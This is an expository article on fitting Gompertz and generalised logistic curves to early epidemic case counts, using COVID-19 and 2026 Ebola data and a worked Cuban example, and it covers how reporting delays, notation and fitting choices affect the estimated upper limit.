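# Fitting Gompertz and generalised logistic curves to early epidemic case counts, and what the fitted upper limit tells a forecaster

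## Cumulative case counts and curves that level off

During an epidemic, health authorities publish daily and cumulative case counts. The daily count is the number of new cases reported on one day, and the cumulative count, C, is the number of all cases reported up to and including that day. When an outbreak runs its course, a plot of C against time tends to be S-shaped, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Early in an outbreak, forecasters fit an S-shaped curve to the counts so far and take the height at which it levels off, the upper limit M, as the total number of cases the outbreak will end with. Researchers had fitted such curves to smallpox, influenza and Ebola before 2020, and many of them turned to COVID-19 in the spring of that year.

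Five days of data from Costa Rica, which found its first COVID-19 case on 6 March 2020, show how the two counts relate. The figures come from *Using generalized logistics regression to forecast population infected by Covid-19* (Villalobos Arias, 2020).

| Date (2020) | Daily count | Cumulative count C |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 19 | 177 |
| 25 March | 24 | 201 |
| 26 March | 30 | 231 |
| 27 March | 32 | 263 |
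| 28 March | 32 | 295 |

Each cumulative count is the previous one plus the day's new cases, so 177 + 24 = 201. Subtracting one total from the next gives back the daily count. The two series hold the same information, but they look very different on a chart. A few days earlier, Costa Rica had reported 26 new cases on a Friday and 4 on the Saturday, a drop of 85%. The cumulative count rose from 113 to 117 that Saturday, and the slowdown would be easy to miss on a plot of the whole month.

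A cumulative case count falls only when the authorities revise past data, because it still includes people who recover or die, and a day without new cases leaves it unchanged. *Dataset of COVID-19 outbreak and potential predictive features in the USA* calculates daily new cases as the difference between successive county totals. On some days the result was negative because government agencies had re-examined their records and lowered the totals. The dataset sets those days to zero and subtracts the excess from the day before.

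Revisions can also raise case counts. Daily counts spike on 22 July in the Ebola outbreak that came to light in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026, caused by the Bundibugyo virus. In a notice published that August, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) explained that the spike marks the end of a data reconciliation, in which officials added cases from earlier in the outbreak, all on one date. A curve fitted through that date therefore reflects the reporting change as well as the epidemic.

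### Reported cases and infections

A reported case is an infection that somebody noticed, tested and recorded. Most problems with case counts come from infections missed at one of these steps and from the time the steps take. According to the notes to a set of UK Government briefing slides (2020), cases entered the British count when the laboratory finished the test, perhaps a few days after the sample was taken, and there were more cases than those confirmed.

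The number of uncounted cases is usually a guess, and it can be large. In July 2026 the Congolese authorities had counted a little over 1,960 Ebola cases. WHO's emergencies director, Chikwe Ihekweazu, said that modelling put the true scale at "at least two to four times" that number, according to The Jordan Times' *DRC Ebola outbreak two to four times bigger than official scale* (2026). In August, with the count above 5,000, Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that responders were detecting and reporting only 30–40% of cases, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak may be three times the official size*. Boum said this was partly because Bundibugyo infections are milder than those of the Zaire strain and often cause no bleeding, so they are mistaken for other illnesses.

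The definition of a case also matters. At the end of May 2026, WHO cut its number of suspected Ebola cases in Congo from 906 to 116. Some of the removed cases had been confirmed, but many more had turned out to be other diseases or unrelated fevers, according to CBS News' *WHO scales back number of suspected Ebola cases in Congo*. The confirmed count was then 321. A forecaster who had mixed the two definitions would have seen a sharp fall in cases that had not happened.

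Case counts also depend on testing. The Congolese response began with 2 laboratories and had 22 by late August 2026. More laboratories find more cases, even if the virus spreads no faster. WHO attributed part of the growth in early August to better surveillance and testing, but most of it to the outbreak itself.

Delays work in the opposite direction, because counts for the most recent days are always too low at first. WHO's *Weekly External Situation Report 15* (2026) gives 1,782 new confirmed cases for the three weeks to 23 August, 57 fewer than in the three weeks before. WHO warned against treating this as the start of a decline, citing late reports and reconciliation of old records. In the city of Bunia, reported cases had fallen by 6.6% while deaths had risen by 29.8%, which can happen when responders miss more of the patients who survive. WHO was right to be cautious, as the cumulative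 count rose from 5,584 on 23 August to 12,550 on 2 December, according to its *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

Where clinics and offices close at weekends, fewer reports go out, and the backlog arrives early the following week. *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data* examined such effects in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, chosen because its good health care was expected to make the data unusually reliable. Even so, Johns Hopkins University, which maintained the database, had revised the record by spreading a batch of probable cases first posted on 12 June 2020 over the preceding two months.

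### The growth rate, and why it falls

The most useful single number in an early case series is the growth rate g, the proportional increase of the cumulative count per day. On a chart of ln C, the natural logarithm of the count, g is the slope. Two counts are enough to compute it. Between 24 and 28 March, Costa Rica's count went from 177 to 295 in four days:

g = (ln 295 − ln 177) / 4 = 0.511 / 4 ≈ 0.128 per day.

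A slope of 0.128 means the count multiplies by e^0.128, or about 1.136, each day and doubles every five and a half days.

Under-reporting distorts g only when the share of infections that the authorities find changes, for example because twenty new laboratories open. If they find a steady third of all infections, C is a third of the true total every day, so ln C is lower by a constant and its slope is the same. Even a steady share lowers M, because a curve fitted to reported cases levels off at a number of reported cases, which in this example would be a third of the infections. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) accordingly defines the limit as the maximum cumulative number of reported cases.

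Early in an outbreak, g is often close to constant. Nearly everyone an infected person meets can still catch the disease, and as long as people don't change their behaviour, each infected person passes it on to about the same number of others. Twice as many infected people then produce twice as many new infections, so cases grow exponentially. This is an idealisation, and *Is it growing exponentially fast?* points out that researchers often assume it partly because it makes the equations convenient, and that a short early series may not contain enough information to distinguish exponential growth from slower growth.

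Exponential growth cannot last. If Costa Rica's count had kept growing at 0.128 per day, it would have reached about 13,600 after 30 days, 630,000 after 60 and 29 million after 90, but the country has only about five million people.

Long before an outbreak runs short of people to infect, people hear about it and stay at home, wash their hands or keep away from funerals. Governments close schools, trace contacts and isolate the sick. The number of susceptible people also falls as those infected recover with immunity or die. All of this lowers the number of people each case infects, but on very different timescales, and the shortage of susceptible people had little effect in the first wave of COVID-19. By March 2020, as *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak* recounts, lockdown and quarantine had reduced new daily cases in mainland China outside Hubei province to single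 digits, while most of the population was still susceptible. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* warns that models with exponential growth can greatly overestimate an epidemic's size if they leave out interventions and changes in behaviour.

### The S-shape in numbers

When g starts high and falls towards zero, the cumulative count follows an S-shaped curve. The invented outbreak below has an upper limit M of 10,000 and was generated from the logistic, the simplest such curve.

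| Day | C | New cases in the past ten days | Average g in the past ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | | |
| 10 | 180 | 155 | 0.197 |
| 20 | 1,192 | 1,012 | 0.189 |
| 30 | 5,000 | 3,808 | 0.143 |
| 40 | 8,808 | 3,808 | 0.057 |
| 50 | 9,820 | 1,012 | 0.011 |
| 60 | 9,975 | 155 | 0.002 |

Day 30 is the inflection point, when daily new cases peak. After that, the cumulative count still rises, but by less each day, and it approaches M without reaching it.

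In this example the growth rate g falls from the start, while daily new cases keep rising for a month. The data before the peak therefore contain, in principle, some information about the coming bend, and forecasting M from an early fit depends on it. But g falls only from 0.197 in the first ten days to 0.189 in the next ten, and a few late laboratory reports could hide a change that small or produce a false one.

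The logistic curve is symmetric, so its decline in daily cases mirrors the rise. Real epidemics often rise fast and fade slowly, which is one reason forecasters prefer the Gompertz and generalised logistic curves, which allow for this asymmetry.

### Describing the counts or modelling transmission

The formulas for S-shaped curves contain nothing specific to viruses, and modellers also use them for the growth of bacterial colonies and tumours. Kriston (2020), in *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth*, calls such models phenomenological (descriptive), meaning that the modeller looks for a mathematical function that fits the observed data well, without clear assumptions about the underlying process. In a mechanistic model, by contrast, the equations represent transmission itself.

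The standard mechanistic model is SIR. It divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and can infect others, and R who are removed, meaning that they have recovered with immunity or died. People move from one group to the next:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which an infected person would infect others if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infected people leave the infected group. At the start S is almost equal to N, and I grows exponentially at the rate β − γ, which is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day. The number of infected people stops growing when βS/N falls to γ, which in this example happens when a third of the population is still susceptible. The model's cumulative count is also S-shaped, and the model explains the bend by the fall in the number of susceptible people.

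Spain's cumulative case curve had clearly bent by 29 April 2020, but not because the virus was running out of people to infect. Spain had 213,942 reported cases that day, in the data that Català, Alonso and colleagues (2020) used for their forecasts in *Empirical model for short-time prediction of COVID-19 spreading*. That is fewer than one in two hundred Spaniards, and even if the true figure was ten times higher, nowhere near two thirds of the country had caught the virus. Català and colleagues argued that government measures were driving the epidemic, and that simple SIR models are not built for a network of contacts that changes with policy. A modeller can let the transmission rate β change over time, but must then say in advance how far it will fall and when. In March 2020 nobody knew how people would respond to a lockdown.

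Villalobos Arias complained that the parameters of SIR are very difficult to determine from only a few days of data. *Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19*, an Italian study, adds that knowledge of how a new disease spreads may develop slowly, so a modeller's initial assumptions may be inaccurate. A descriptive curve needs only three or four parameters and one column of case counts, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control offered for download. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, still recommend growth curves early in an outbreak, for much the same reasons.

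The curve's simple equations leave out transmission, so a forecaster cannot use them to estimate what would happen if schools reopened. For that reason *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, a forecasting paper from the 2014 Ebola epidemic, treats mechanistic models as ultimately preferable, and recommends simpler approaches alongside them when there are too few observations to calibrate a complex model. A descriptive curve also hides the problem of the unknown β without solving it. A forecaster who extends the curve to its upper limit assumes that the slowdown seen so far will continue along the same mathematical path, whatever governments and their citizens do next.

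That assumption matters little when the series is nearly complete. By day 50 of the invented outbreak, the count is 9,820, already close to the M of 10,000. On day 10 the count is 180 and M is more than fifty times higher, and a health ministry would most like to know M at about that stage. In April 2020 Villalobos Arias hypothesised that the first 20, 30 or 35 days of data could be used to find the parameters of the curve that would eventually fit the whole outbreak. If that holds, an M fitted early should be close to the final count and change little when another week of data is added.

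## The Gompertz and generalised logistic curves

Each S-shaped curve is a rule for how the growth rate g falls on the way to the upper limit. The rule is simplest for the plain logistic, where g falls in a straight line as the count rises:

C(t) = M / (1 + exp(−at + b))

g = a(1 − C/M)

The parameter b only moves the curve earlier or later. The growth rate g is close to a while C is much smaller than M, falls to a/2 when C is half of M, and would be zero at M. The number of new cases per day, C', is the growth rate times the count, so C' = aC(1 − C/M). This product is small when C is near zero or near M, and daily cases in a logistic outbreak peak when C reaches M/2.

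The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic equation in 1838 to describe the growth of human populations. *Why logistic (sigmoid) ogive and not autocatalytic curve?* recounts that he named the curve "logistic" in 1845 and calculated an upper limit of 6,583,700 for Belgium's population, which now exceeds eleven million.

### The Gompertz curve

The Gompertz curve has three parameters, M, b and c:

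C(t) = M exp(−b exp(−ct))

Taking logarithms gives ln C = ln M − b exp(−ct). The growth rate is the slope of ln C, so differentiating gives

g = bc exp(−ct)

On day 0, g is bc, and on every later day it is e^(−c) times its value the day before. If c = 0.1, g falls by 9.5% each day and halves about once a week. This constant proportional decline defines the Gompertz curve. Laird (1965) fitted the curve to tumours in mice, rats and rabbits, and described such growth in *Dynamics of Tumour Growth* as "an exponential process limited by an exponential retardation".

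The logarithm of the formula also shows that b exp(−ct) equals ln(M/C). Putting this into the expression for g removes the time t and leaves a rule that depends only on the count:

g = c ln(M/C)

C' = cC ln(M/C)

M sets the height of the curve and c its pace. The parameter b sets where on the curve the series starts, because C(0) = M e^(−b). Doubling b delays the whole outbreak by (ln 2)/c days (about seven if c = 0.1) without changing the curve's shape.

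Daily cases are g times C. Each day, C grows by a proportion g and g shrinks by a proportion c, so daily cases rise while g is larger than c and peak when g = c. At the peak, ln(M/C) = 1, so C = M/e, or 36.8% of the upper limit. This happens at t = (ln b)/c, when there are cM/e new cases per day.

On a Gompertz curve, g is highest at the start and falls throughout, but the peak in daily cases is easy to mistake for a peak in g. Molina-Cuevas (2020), in *Choosing a growth curve to model the Covid-19 outbreak*, defines the growth rate as C'/C, the same as g, but states that it reaches its maximum at the inflection point. The values he lists as maximum growth rates are the values of g on the day daily cases peak.

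Early on, g can be implausibly high because c ln(M/C) grows without bound as C approaches zero. With M = 10,000 and c = 0.1, g is 0.23 per day at 1,000 cases, 0.46 at 100 and 0.92 at a single case, a rate that would multiply the count by 2.5 in a day. Tumour modellers have the same problem. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* reports no such unbounded growth in its experiments and therefore uses a modified Gompertz model with a constant growth rate until the tumour reaches 1/e of its limit.

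The Gompertz curve comes from the work of Benjamin Gompertz, a London actuary who described in 1825 how death rates rise with age. Tjørve and Tjørve (2017) trace its later uses in *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*. Insurers adopted his method quickly, and in the 1920s forecasters applied the curve to tobacco sales, railway traffic and the demand for cars. Biologists then used it for cattle and razor clams, and later for bacteria.

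### The generalised logistic curve

The generalised logistic (GL) curve adds an exponent α to the logistic:

C(t) = M / (1 + exp(−at + b))^α

To find its growth rate, write u for exp(−at + b). Then ln C = ln M − α ln(1 + u), and the slope is αa·u/(1 + u). From the formula itself, 1/(1 + u) is (C/M)^(1/α), so

g = αa(1 − (C/M)^(1/α))

When α = 1, this is the logistic rule. For any other α, g still starts close to a constant, αa, so a GL outbreak begins with exponential growth.

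The race between the two rates also gives the GL peak. Here g shrinks by a proportion a(C/M)^(1/α) per day, and daily cases peak when g equals that. If x stands for (C/M)^(1/α), the condition is α(1 − x) = x, which gives x = α/(α + 1) and therefore

C = M(α/(α + 1))^α

The peak occurs at t = (b + ln α)/a. The parameters M and b have the same roles as in the logistic, a sets how fast the curve approaches its limit, and α sets the asymmetry. When α is 0.5, the peak comes when the curve reaches 58% of M, so cases build up slowly and stop abruptly. When α is above 1, the peak comes before the curve reaches half of M, and cases rise fast and then tail off slowly.

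Villalobos Arias fitted the nearly complete Chinese series up to 31 March 2020 and got an α of 0.88 and an M of 81,149, which puts the peak in daily cases at 51% of M. China's first wave was therefore almost a plain logistic. For South Korea, where small numbers of new cases kept appearing, he replaced M with a straight line that rises by about 93 cases a day. That curve fitted better, but it never levels off, so it has no upper limit.

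The plant scientist F. J. Richards proposed this family in 1959 as a flexible curve for fitting growth data, and many papers call it the Richards curve. They usually write it as a differential equation:

C' = rC(1 − (C/M)^ν)

This is the GL rule multiplied by C, with r = αa and ν = 1/α. Vasconcelos, Macêdo and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling fatality curves of COVID-19 and the effectiveness of intervention strategies*, fitted it to cumulative deaths and discarded any fit with ν outside the range 0 to 1. In GL terms, they accepted only fits with α above 1, in which daily deaths peak when the cumulative total is between 37% and 50% of M. They took the restriction from work on case counts, where it would have narrowly excluded the Chinese fit.

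Their paper also models a government intervention as a switch from one Richards curve to another with a smaller upper limit, M. The two curves must have the same height and slope on the day of the switch. An M fitted before the switch is therefore wrong afterwards.

### From GL to Gompertz

The GL curve turns into the Gompertz curve as α grows without bound. The letter b has different meanings in the two formulas, so let B be the Gompertz one, and choose the GL b so that e^b = B/α. The GL formula becomes

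C(t) = M / (1 + (B/α) exp(−at))^α

As α grows, (1 + x/α)^α approaches e^x. The denominator therefore approaches exp(B exp(−at)), and C approaches M exp(−B exp(−at)), which is a Gompertz curve with c = a. The growth rates converge too, since α(1 − (C/M)^(1/α)) approaches ln(M/C).

| α | Count at the peak | g/a when C = M/10 | g/a when C = M/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logistic) | 0.5000 M | 0.900 | 0.500 |
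| 10 | 0.3855 M | 2.057 | 0.670 |
| 1,000 | 0.3681 M | 2.300 | 0.693 |
| Gompertz | 0.3679 M | 2.303 | 0.693 |

At α = 10 the peak is already within two percentage points of the Gompertz value, and at 1,000 the two curves are too close to tell apart using any real case series. Fitted values do get that large, with α reaching about 1,024 in one of Villalobos Arias's fits for Costa Rica.

The limit also means that no GL curve can peak below 37% of M. If daily cases peak when only a quarter of the eventual total has occurred, neither curve can reproduce that shape. Tjørve and Tjørve's version of the Richards family has a shape parameter d, equal to 1 + 1/α, and peaks at d^(1/(1 − d)) of M. Values of d between 0 and 1, which no positive α can produce, put the peak below 37%. At d = 2/3 the curve is the von Bertalanffy curve, common in studies of animal growth, which peaks at 8/27 of M, or 30%.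 *A general Richards family growth curve fit in European livestock* uses Tjørve and Tjørve's version for body weight.

### How slowly a Gompertz curve levels off

The invented outbreak with 10,000 cases came from a logistic curve with a = 0.2 and a peak on day 30. A Gompertz curve with the same M, the same peak date and c = 0.1 has the same growth rate on the peak day, 0.1 per day.

| Day | Logistic C | Logistic cases still to come | Gompertz C | Gompertz cases still to come |
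|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 9,820 | 6 | 9,994 |
| 20 | 1,192 | 8,808 | 660 | 9,340 |
| 30 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,679 | 6,321 |
| 40 | 8,808 | 1,192 | 6,922 | 3,078 |
| 50 | 9,820 | 180 | 8,734 | 1,266 |
| 60 | 9,975 | 25 | 9,514 | 486 |
| 70 | 9,997 | 3 | 9,819 | 181 |

The logistic reaches 99% of its limit on day 53 and the Gompertz curve on day 76, which is twice as long after the peak. Close to the limit, the number of cases still to come shrinks by a proportion a per day on the logistic and c per day on the Gompertz curve. On the peak day, g is a/2 on the logistic and c on the Gompertz curve. If the two curves have the same g at the peak, then c = a/2, and the number of cases still to come shrinks half as fast on the Gompertz curve near the limit.

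Fits to real counts show nearly the same ratio. Molina-Cuevas fitted both curves to the European Union's cumulative cases up to 28 April 2020. His logistic included an extra constant that shifts the curve up or down. He obtained a = 0.130 for the logistic and c = 0.071 for Gompertz, and both curves put the peak around day 70. He counted an outbreak as over when the curve came within one case of its limit, which took 177 days on the logistic and 265 on the Gompertz curve. The limits were about 978,000 cases for the logistic and 1,124,000 for Gompertz.

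He preferred the Gompertz and Richards curves because the logistic tended to level off too soon after the last data point. He also warned that lifting lockdowns could make case counts accelerate again. None of these curves can reproduce a second rise, since each has exactly one peak in daily cases.

### Two models called "generalised logistic"

Epidemiologists also use the name "generalised logistic" for a model that puts its extra exponent somewhere else. The generalised logistic growth model (GLM) is

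C' = rC^p(1 − C/M)

In *GrowthPredict*, a software guide for fitting such models, Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2024) explain what p does. With p = 1 the model is the plain logistic. With p = 0 the early daily count is constant, and values in between give growth slower than exponential. They expect slower growth when a disease spreads through close contact, as Ebola does, and people's contacts are limited.

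If p = 0.5 and the limit is so far away that the bracket is practically 1, then C' ≈ r√C, and the count grows roughly as the square of time. The growth rate g is about r/√C, which halves each time the count quadruples. In a GLM, g can therefore fall while the limit has almost no effect on growth, which cannot happen in the GL curve. An early fall in g doesn't necessarily mean that the bend is coming.

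The two models also peak at different points. Daily cases in the GLM are highest when p(1 − C/M) = C/M, that is, at

C = pM/(p + 1)

The peak comes at half of M for p = 1, 44% for p = 0.8 and 33% for p = 0.5. Since p lies between 0 and 1, a GLM never peaks above M/2, but it can peak well below 37% of M, the lower limit for the GL curve.

A third model, the generalised Richards model, has both exponents:

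C' = rC^p(1 − (C/M)^ν)

Its peak is at C = M(p/(p + ν))^(1/ν). Setting ν = 1 gives the GLM result, and setting p = 1 and ν = 1/α gives the GL one. *Generalized Richards model for predicting COVID-19 dynamics in Saudi Arabia* favours this model because it can follow an epidemic through all its phases.

Titles are a poor guide to which model a paper uses. Villalobos Arias's "generalized logistics regression" fits the Richards form, and *A Synergetic R-Shiny Portal for Modeling and Tracking of COVID-19 Data*, which describes an online dashboard, calls the same form the "generalized logistic growth model". *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak*, however, lists four models, with the generalised logistic and generalised Richards models as separate entries. *Discrete Gompertz and Generalized Logistic models for early monitoring* (2022), a study of COVID-19 in Cuba, abbreviates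 its model to GL but uses the GLM equation.

The Cuban paper also shows how much the choice of equation can matter. It fits a Gompertz curve and a GLM to the same 35 days of smoothed counts from the spring of 2020. The Gompertz fit has M = 2,447 and c = 0.0594, and the GLM fit has M = 1,826, r = 0.589 and p = 0.759. At a count of 1,000, the Gompertz curve gives 53 new cases for the next day and the GLM gives 51. At a count of 1,800, they give 33 and 2. They nearly agree in the middle of the outbreak, although the Gompertz upper limit is about a third higher.

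### Translating the letters

Notation differs between papers, so readers have to translate the symbols before comparing fitted values. The letter α, for example, can stand for the GL exponent, its reciprocal, the p of the GLM or the upper limit.

Some Gompertz equations do not include the upper limit M as a parameter. Chowell and colleagues write C' = rC exp(−bt), as do Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*. Their b is the decline rate c, and their r is the growth rate on day 0. The upper limit can be calculated from these as M = C(0) exp(r/b).

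Villalobos Arias's formula has −at in the exponent, but his fitted values of a are negative. With both minus signs the curve would fall, so the values of a need to be made positive.

*Prospective Prediction of Future SARS-CoV-2 Infections Using Empirical Data* (2020) calls the Gompertz limit N_M and describes it as the number of people who must catch the virus before the population reaches herd immunity. The formula does not support that reading, and growth in Spain's case count slowed long before the country was near herd immunity.

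| Source | Curve | Upper limit M | Rate | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molina-Cuevas | Gompertz | a | c is b | none |
| Tjørve and Tjørve | Gompertz | A | c is k_G | none |
| *Prospective Prediction of Future SARS-CoV-2 Infections Using Empirical Data* | Gompertz | N_M | c is r | none |
| *Discrete Gompertz and Generalized Logistic models for early monitoring* | Gompertz | K | c is γ | none |
| Molina-Cuevas | GL | a | a is b | α is 1/d |
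| Vasconcelos and colleagues | GL | K | a is αr | α is 1/α |
| *A Synergetic R-Shiny Portal for Modeling and Tracking of COVID-19 Data* | GL | α | a is ν/k | α is 1/ν |
| Chowell and colleagues | GLM | K₀ | r | p |
| Liyanage and colleagues | GLM | k | r | p is α |
| *Discrete Gompertz and Generalized Logistic models for early monitoring* | GLM | K | r is γ | p is μ |

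## How a curve is fitted to a case series

To fit a curve, a forecaster finds the parameter values that bring it closest to the reported counts. The forecaster must first choose which day the series begins, whether to smooth it and how to measure closeness, and each choice can change the fitted upper limit, M. The Cuban study, *Discrete Gompertz and Generalized Logistic models for early monitoring*, is a good worked example because it includes its code and data, which consist of 61 cumulative counts from 3 cases on 11 March 2020 to 1,781 on 10 May. Anyone can repeat the fit with one choice changed and see how much M changes.

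### The first day and the smoothing

Cuba's first six counts were 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Numbers this small depend heavily on who was tested and are a poor guide to how fast the virus spreads. A forecaster can start the series later, once the count has passed a threshold. Rypdal and Rypdal (2020), in *A parsimonious description and cross-country analysis of COVID-19 epidemic curves*, fitted Gompertz curves to COVID-19 deaths in 73 countries and started each series on the first day with more than one death per million inhabitants.

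When the Gompertz equation is written without M, the upper limit is C(0) exp(r/b), so the fit needs a value for C(0). The forecaster can fix C(0) at the first reported count or estimate it along with the other parameters. The software described by Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2023) in *A MATLAB toolbox to fit and forecast growth trajectories* offers both options. If C(0) is fixed at a value 20% too low, M will also be 20% too low unless r and b change to compensate. Rypdal and Rypdal estimated C(0) as part of the fit.

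The Cuban study then smooths the counts by replacing each one with the average of seven days, from three days before to three days after. Each average includes every day of the week once, which removes most of the weekend effect. Averaging also shrinks single jumps. Cuba's count rose by 50% between 26 and 27 March, from 78 to 117, while the average rose by 21%, from 95 to 115.

A centred seven-day average is unavailable for the last three days of the series, where the forecaster most needs data. The average for 17 April includes the count for 20 April, so on 20 April the latest average is the one for 17 April. Neighbouring averages also share six of their seven days. They lie on a smooth line partly because of this overlap, so a close fit to them is weaker evidence for the curve than it seems.

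### Least squares and the search for a minimum

The usual definition of "closest" is least squares. For each day, the computer subtracts the height of the curve from the reported count, squares the gap and adds up the squares:

sum of squares = Σ (C_i − C(t_i))²

Here C_i is the count reported on day t_i, and C(t_i) is the height of the curve that day. Squaring keeps gaps above and below the curve from cancelling out. It also means that one gap of 10 cases adds as much to the sum of squares as a hundred gaps of one case.

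For a straight line, school algebra gives the answer in one step. The sum of squares is smallest where its derivatives with respect to the slope and the intercept are both zero, and those two conditions are linear equations. A Gompertz curve is only partly so simple. If b and c were known, every height of the curve would be M times a known number s_i = exp(−b exp(−ct_i)), and the best M would be

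M = Σ C_i s_i / Σ s_i²

But b and c are inside exponentials, and the equations for them have no algebraic solution. The problem is therefore *nonlinear* least squares, and the computer has to search for their values.

A typical search starts from a guess for all the parameters. Near that guess, the computer approximates the curve by an expression that is linear in the parameters and solves the easier linear problem. The solution becomes the next guess, and the computer repeats the procedure until the sum of squares stops shrinking.

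The search uses only information near its current guess, so a bad starting guess can lead to a poor fit. Suppose it starts with c = 5 per day. Then exp(−5t) is practically zero from the second day on, and the curve jumps to M almost at once and stays there. The best M for such a curve is roughly the average of all the counts. Small changes in b or c make no difference to the sum of squares, so the software may stop and report a horizontal line as its solution. A local optimum is a stopping point like this, where no small step improves the fit although a much better one exists elsewhere.

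The search can also fail to converge. As long as the counts grow exponentially, a curve with a higher limit always fits slightly better than one with a lower limit, so M keeps rising until it reaches a bound set by the user or the software runs out of iterations. The program may then report a value for M that depends on where the search stopped rather than on the outbreak.

Good starting values prevent many of these failures. For the Gompertz curve, a forecaster can get them from two counts and a guess at M, because ln(M/C) = b exp(−ct) shrinks by a constant proportion each day. Cuba reported 210 cases on 31 March and 1,135 on 20 April. A first guess might be that M is twice the latest count, or 2,270. Then ln(M/C) was 2.38 on the first date and 0.69 on the second, and

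c = ln(2.38 / 0.69) / 20 ≈ 0.062 per day.

If t = 0 on 31 March, b is 2.38. The Cuban study's final value of c was 0.059, so a search that began here would have started close to it.

Another precaution is to run the search from many starting guesses. Chowell and colleagues' toolbox can choose these at random and keep the fit with the smallest sum of squares. If most runs end with the same parameters, the search is less likely to have stopped at a local optimum. If runs with almost equal sums of squares end with very different values of M, the data do not determine M, and a better search will not help.

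### Cumulative counts, logarithms or daily cases

Least squares treats a gap of a given size between the curve and the count the same on any day. *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations* (Chowell and Luo, 2021) notes that the method gives the same weight to all data points. With cumulative counts, though, the gaps tend to grow with the count. A curve that is 10% off misses Cuba's count by 21 cases on 31 March and by 114 on 20 April. After squaring, the second gap adds 29 times as much as the first to the sum being minimised. The fit therefore follows the last days closely and may miss the early ones by a large percentage.

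Rypdal and Rypdal wanted to compare how fast the epidemic grew at the start in different countries, so they fitted the logarithm of the curve to the logarithm of the data. On that scale, a 10% gap between the curve and the data is the same size on every day.

Logarithms create the opposite problem. When Cuba had 3 cases, one more positive test would have raised ln C by 0.29. On 20 April, the same rise would have required 378 more cases. Chance variation in testing during the first week can therefore affect the fit as much as a large error in the latest count. Logarithms make sense for estimating the early growth rate if the series starts late enough. A forecaster who wants M has good reason to care about the latest counts, which are closest to it.

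The third choice is to fit the slope of the curve, C', to the number of new cases per day, as Chowell and colleagues' toolbox does. Under least squares, the days around the peak then dominate the fit. The main advantage is that an error in one day's count doesn't carry over into later counts. If a laboratory reports 50 old cases on one day, only that day's number is 50 too high, whereas a cumulative series includes the extra 50 in every later total. The gaps between a curve and a cumulative series are therefore not independent, and thirty of them contain less information than thirty separate measurements would.

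Daily cases are also easier to describe with a probability distribution. If cases turn up independently of each other, the number on a given day follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance is equal to its mean. A day with an expected 100 cases will typically be off by about 10, and a day with an expected 4 cases by about 2. Maximum likelihood uses this information. It picks the parameters under which the observed numbers would have been most probable, which for the Poisson distribution means making

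Σ [y_i ln f_i − f_i]

as large as possible, where y_i is the number of new cases on day i and f_i is the number expected from the curve. When the gaps are small, this is roughly the same as dividing each squared gap by f_i before adding them up. Busy days still matter more than quiet ones, but by less than under plain least squares.

Real case counts usually vary more than this, because people infect each other in clusters and laboratories report in batches. For such data, Chowell and colleagues offer the negative binomial distribution, whose variance can exceed its mean. When fitting by least squares, they estimate the variance-to-mean ratio by grouping the daily data into blocks of, for example, seven days.

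### The Cuban fit

The Cuban study uses a fourth method. It turns the curves into rules for getting from one day's count to the next, and fits those rules to pairs of successive days. For the Gompertz curve, the rule is

C_(n+1) = C_n + cC_n ln(M/C_n)

The 61 counts give 55 seven-day averages. The study calibrates on the first 35, which form 34 successive pairs, and tests on the other 20. Software then uses least squares to find the values of c and M with which the rule best predicts the second average in each pair from the first.

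Dividing the Gompertz rule by C_n shows what the fit does:

(C_(n+1) − C_n) / C_n = c ln M − c ln C_n

If we plot the proportional daily increase in cumulative cases, C, against ln C, the Gompertz curve is a straight line with slope −c that reaches zero at the upper limit, C = M. In the smoothed Cuban data, the daily increase fell from 41% at 10 cases to 5.7% at about 920. Fitting the curve means drawing a line through these points and extending it to zero to estimate M.

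The Gompertz rule is linear in c and in c ln M, so it can be fitted without a search, although the study used a nonlinear routine. The GLM still needs a search because of its exponent p. In *Discrete Gompertz Scheme and Bootstrap Analysis for Early Monitoring*, Pérez-Maldonado, Bravo-Castillero and colleagues (2022) posted the Gompertz program with its output. A separate calculation from the printed counts gives the same M, 2,447. The study's M for the GLM is 1,826.

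The straight line also shows how much weight the fit gives each pair. The study measures gaps between the data and the fit as numbers of cases, so a gap in the proportional increase is weighted in proportion to C_n². The last ten of the 34 pairs carry 86% of the total weight, and the first 17 carry 2%. It is just as easy to weight every pair equally, or to leave out the days before the smoothed count reached 100.

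| Pairs used | Weight | Gompertz M |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 | Proportional to C² (as in the study) | 2,447 |
| All 34 | Equal | about 2,480 |
| The 21 from 100 cases on | Proportional to C² | about 2,520 |
| The 21 from 100 cases on | Equal | about 2,710 |

All four values come from fitting the same curve to the same outbreak, and a forecaster could defend any of them. Changing only the weights makes little difference here, because the early and late points lie close to the same line. Leaving out the early days makes more difference, especially when all days are weighted equally. The spread is 11%, which is small compared with the gap between the two models.

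The method gives a meaningless upper limit if it is applied too early. The first five averages include counts up to 21 March, and the proportional increase was rising over that period. A line through the four pairs from these averages slopes up instead of down, with c = −0.15, and crosses zero at 0.6 cases. The calculation therefore returns an "upper limit" smaller than the first reported count, and the software may not warn the user.

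### Checking the fit

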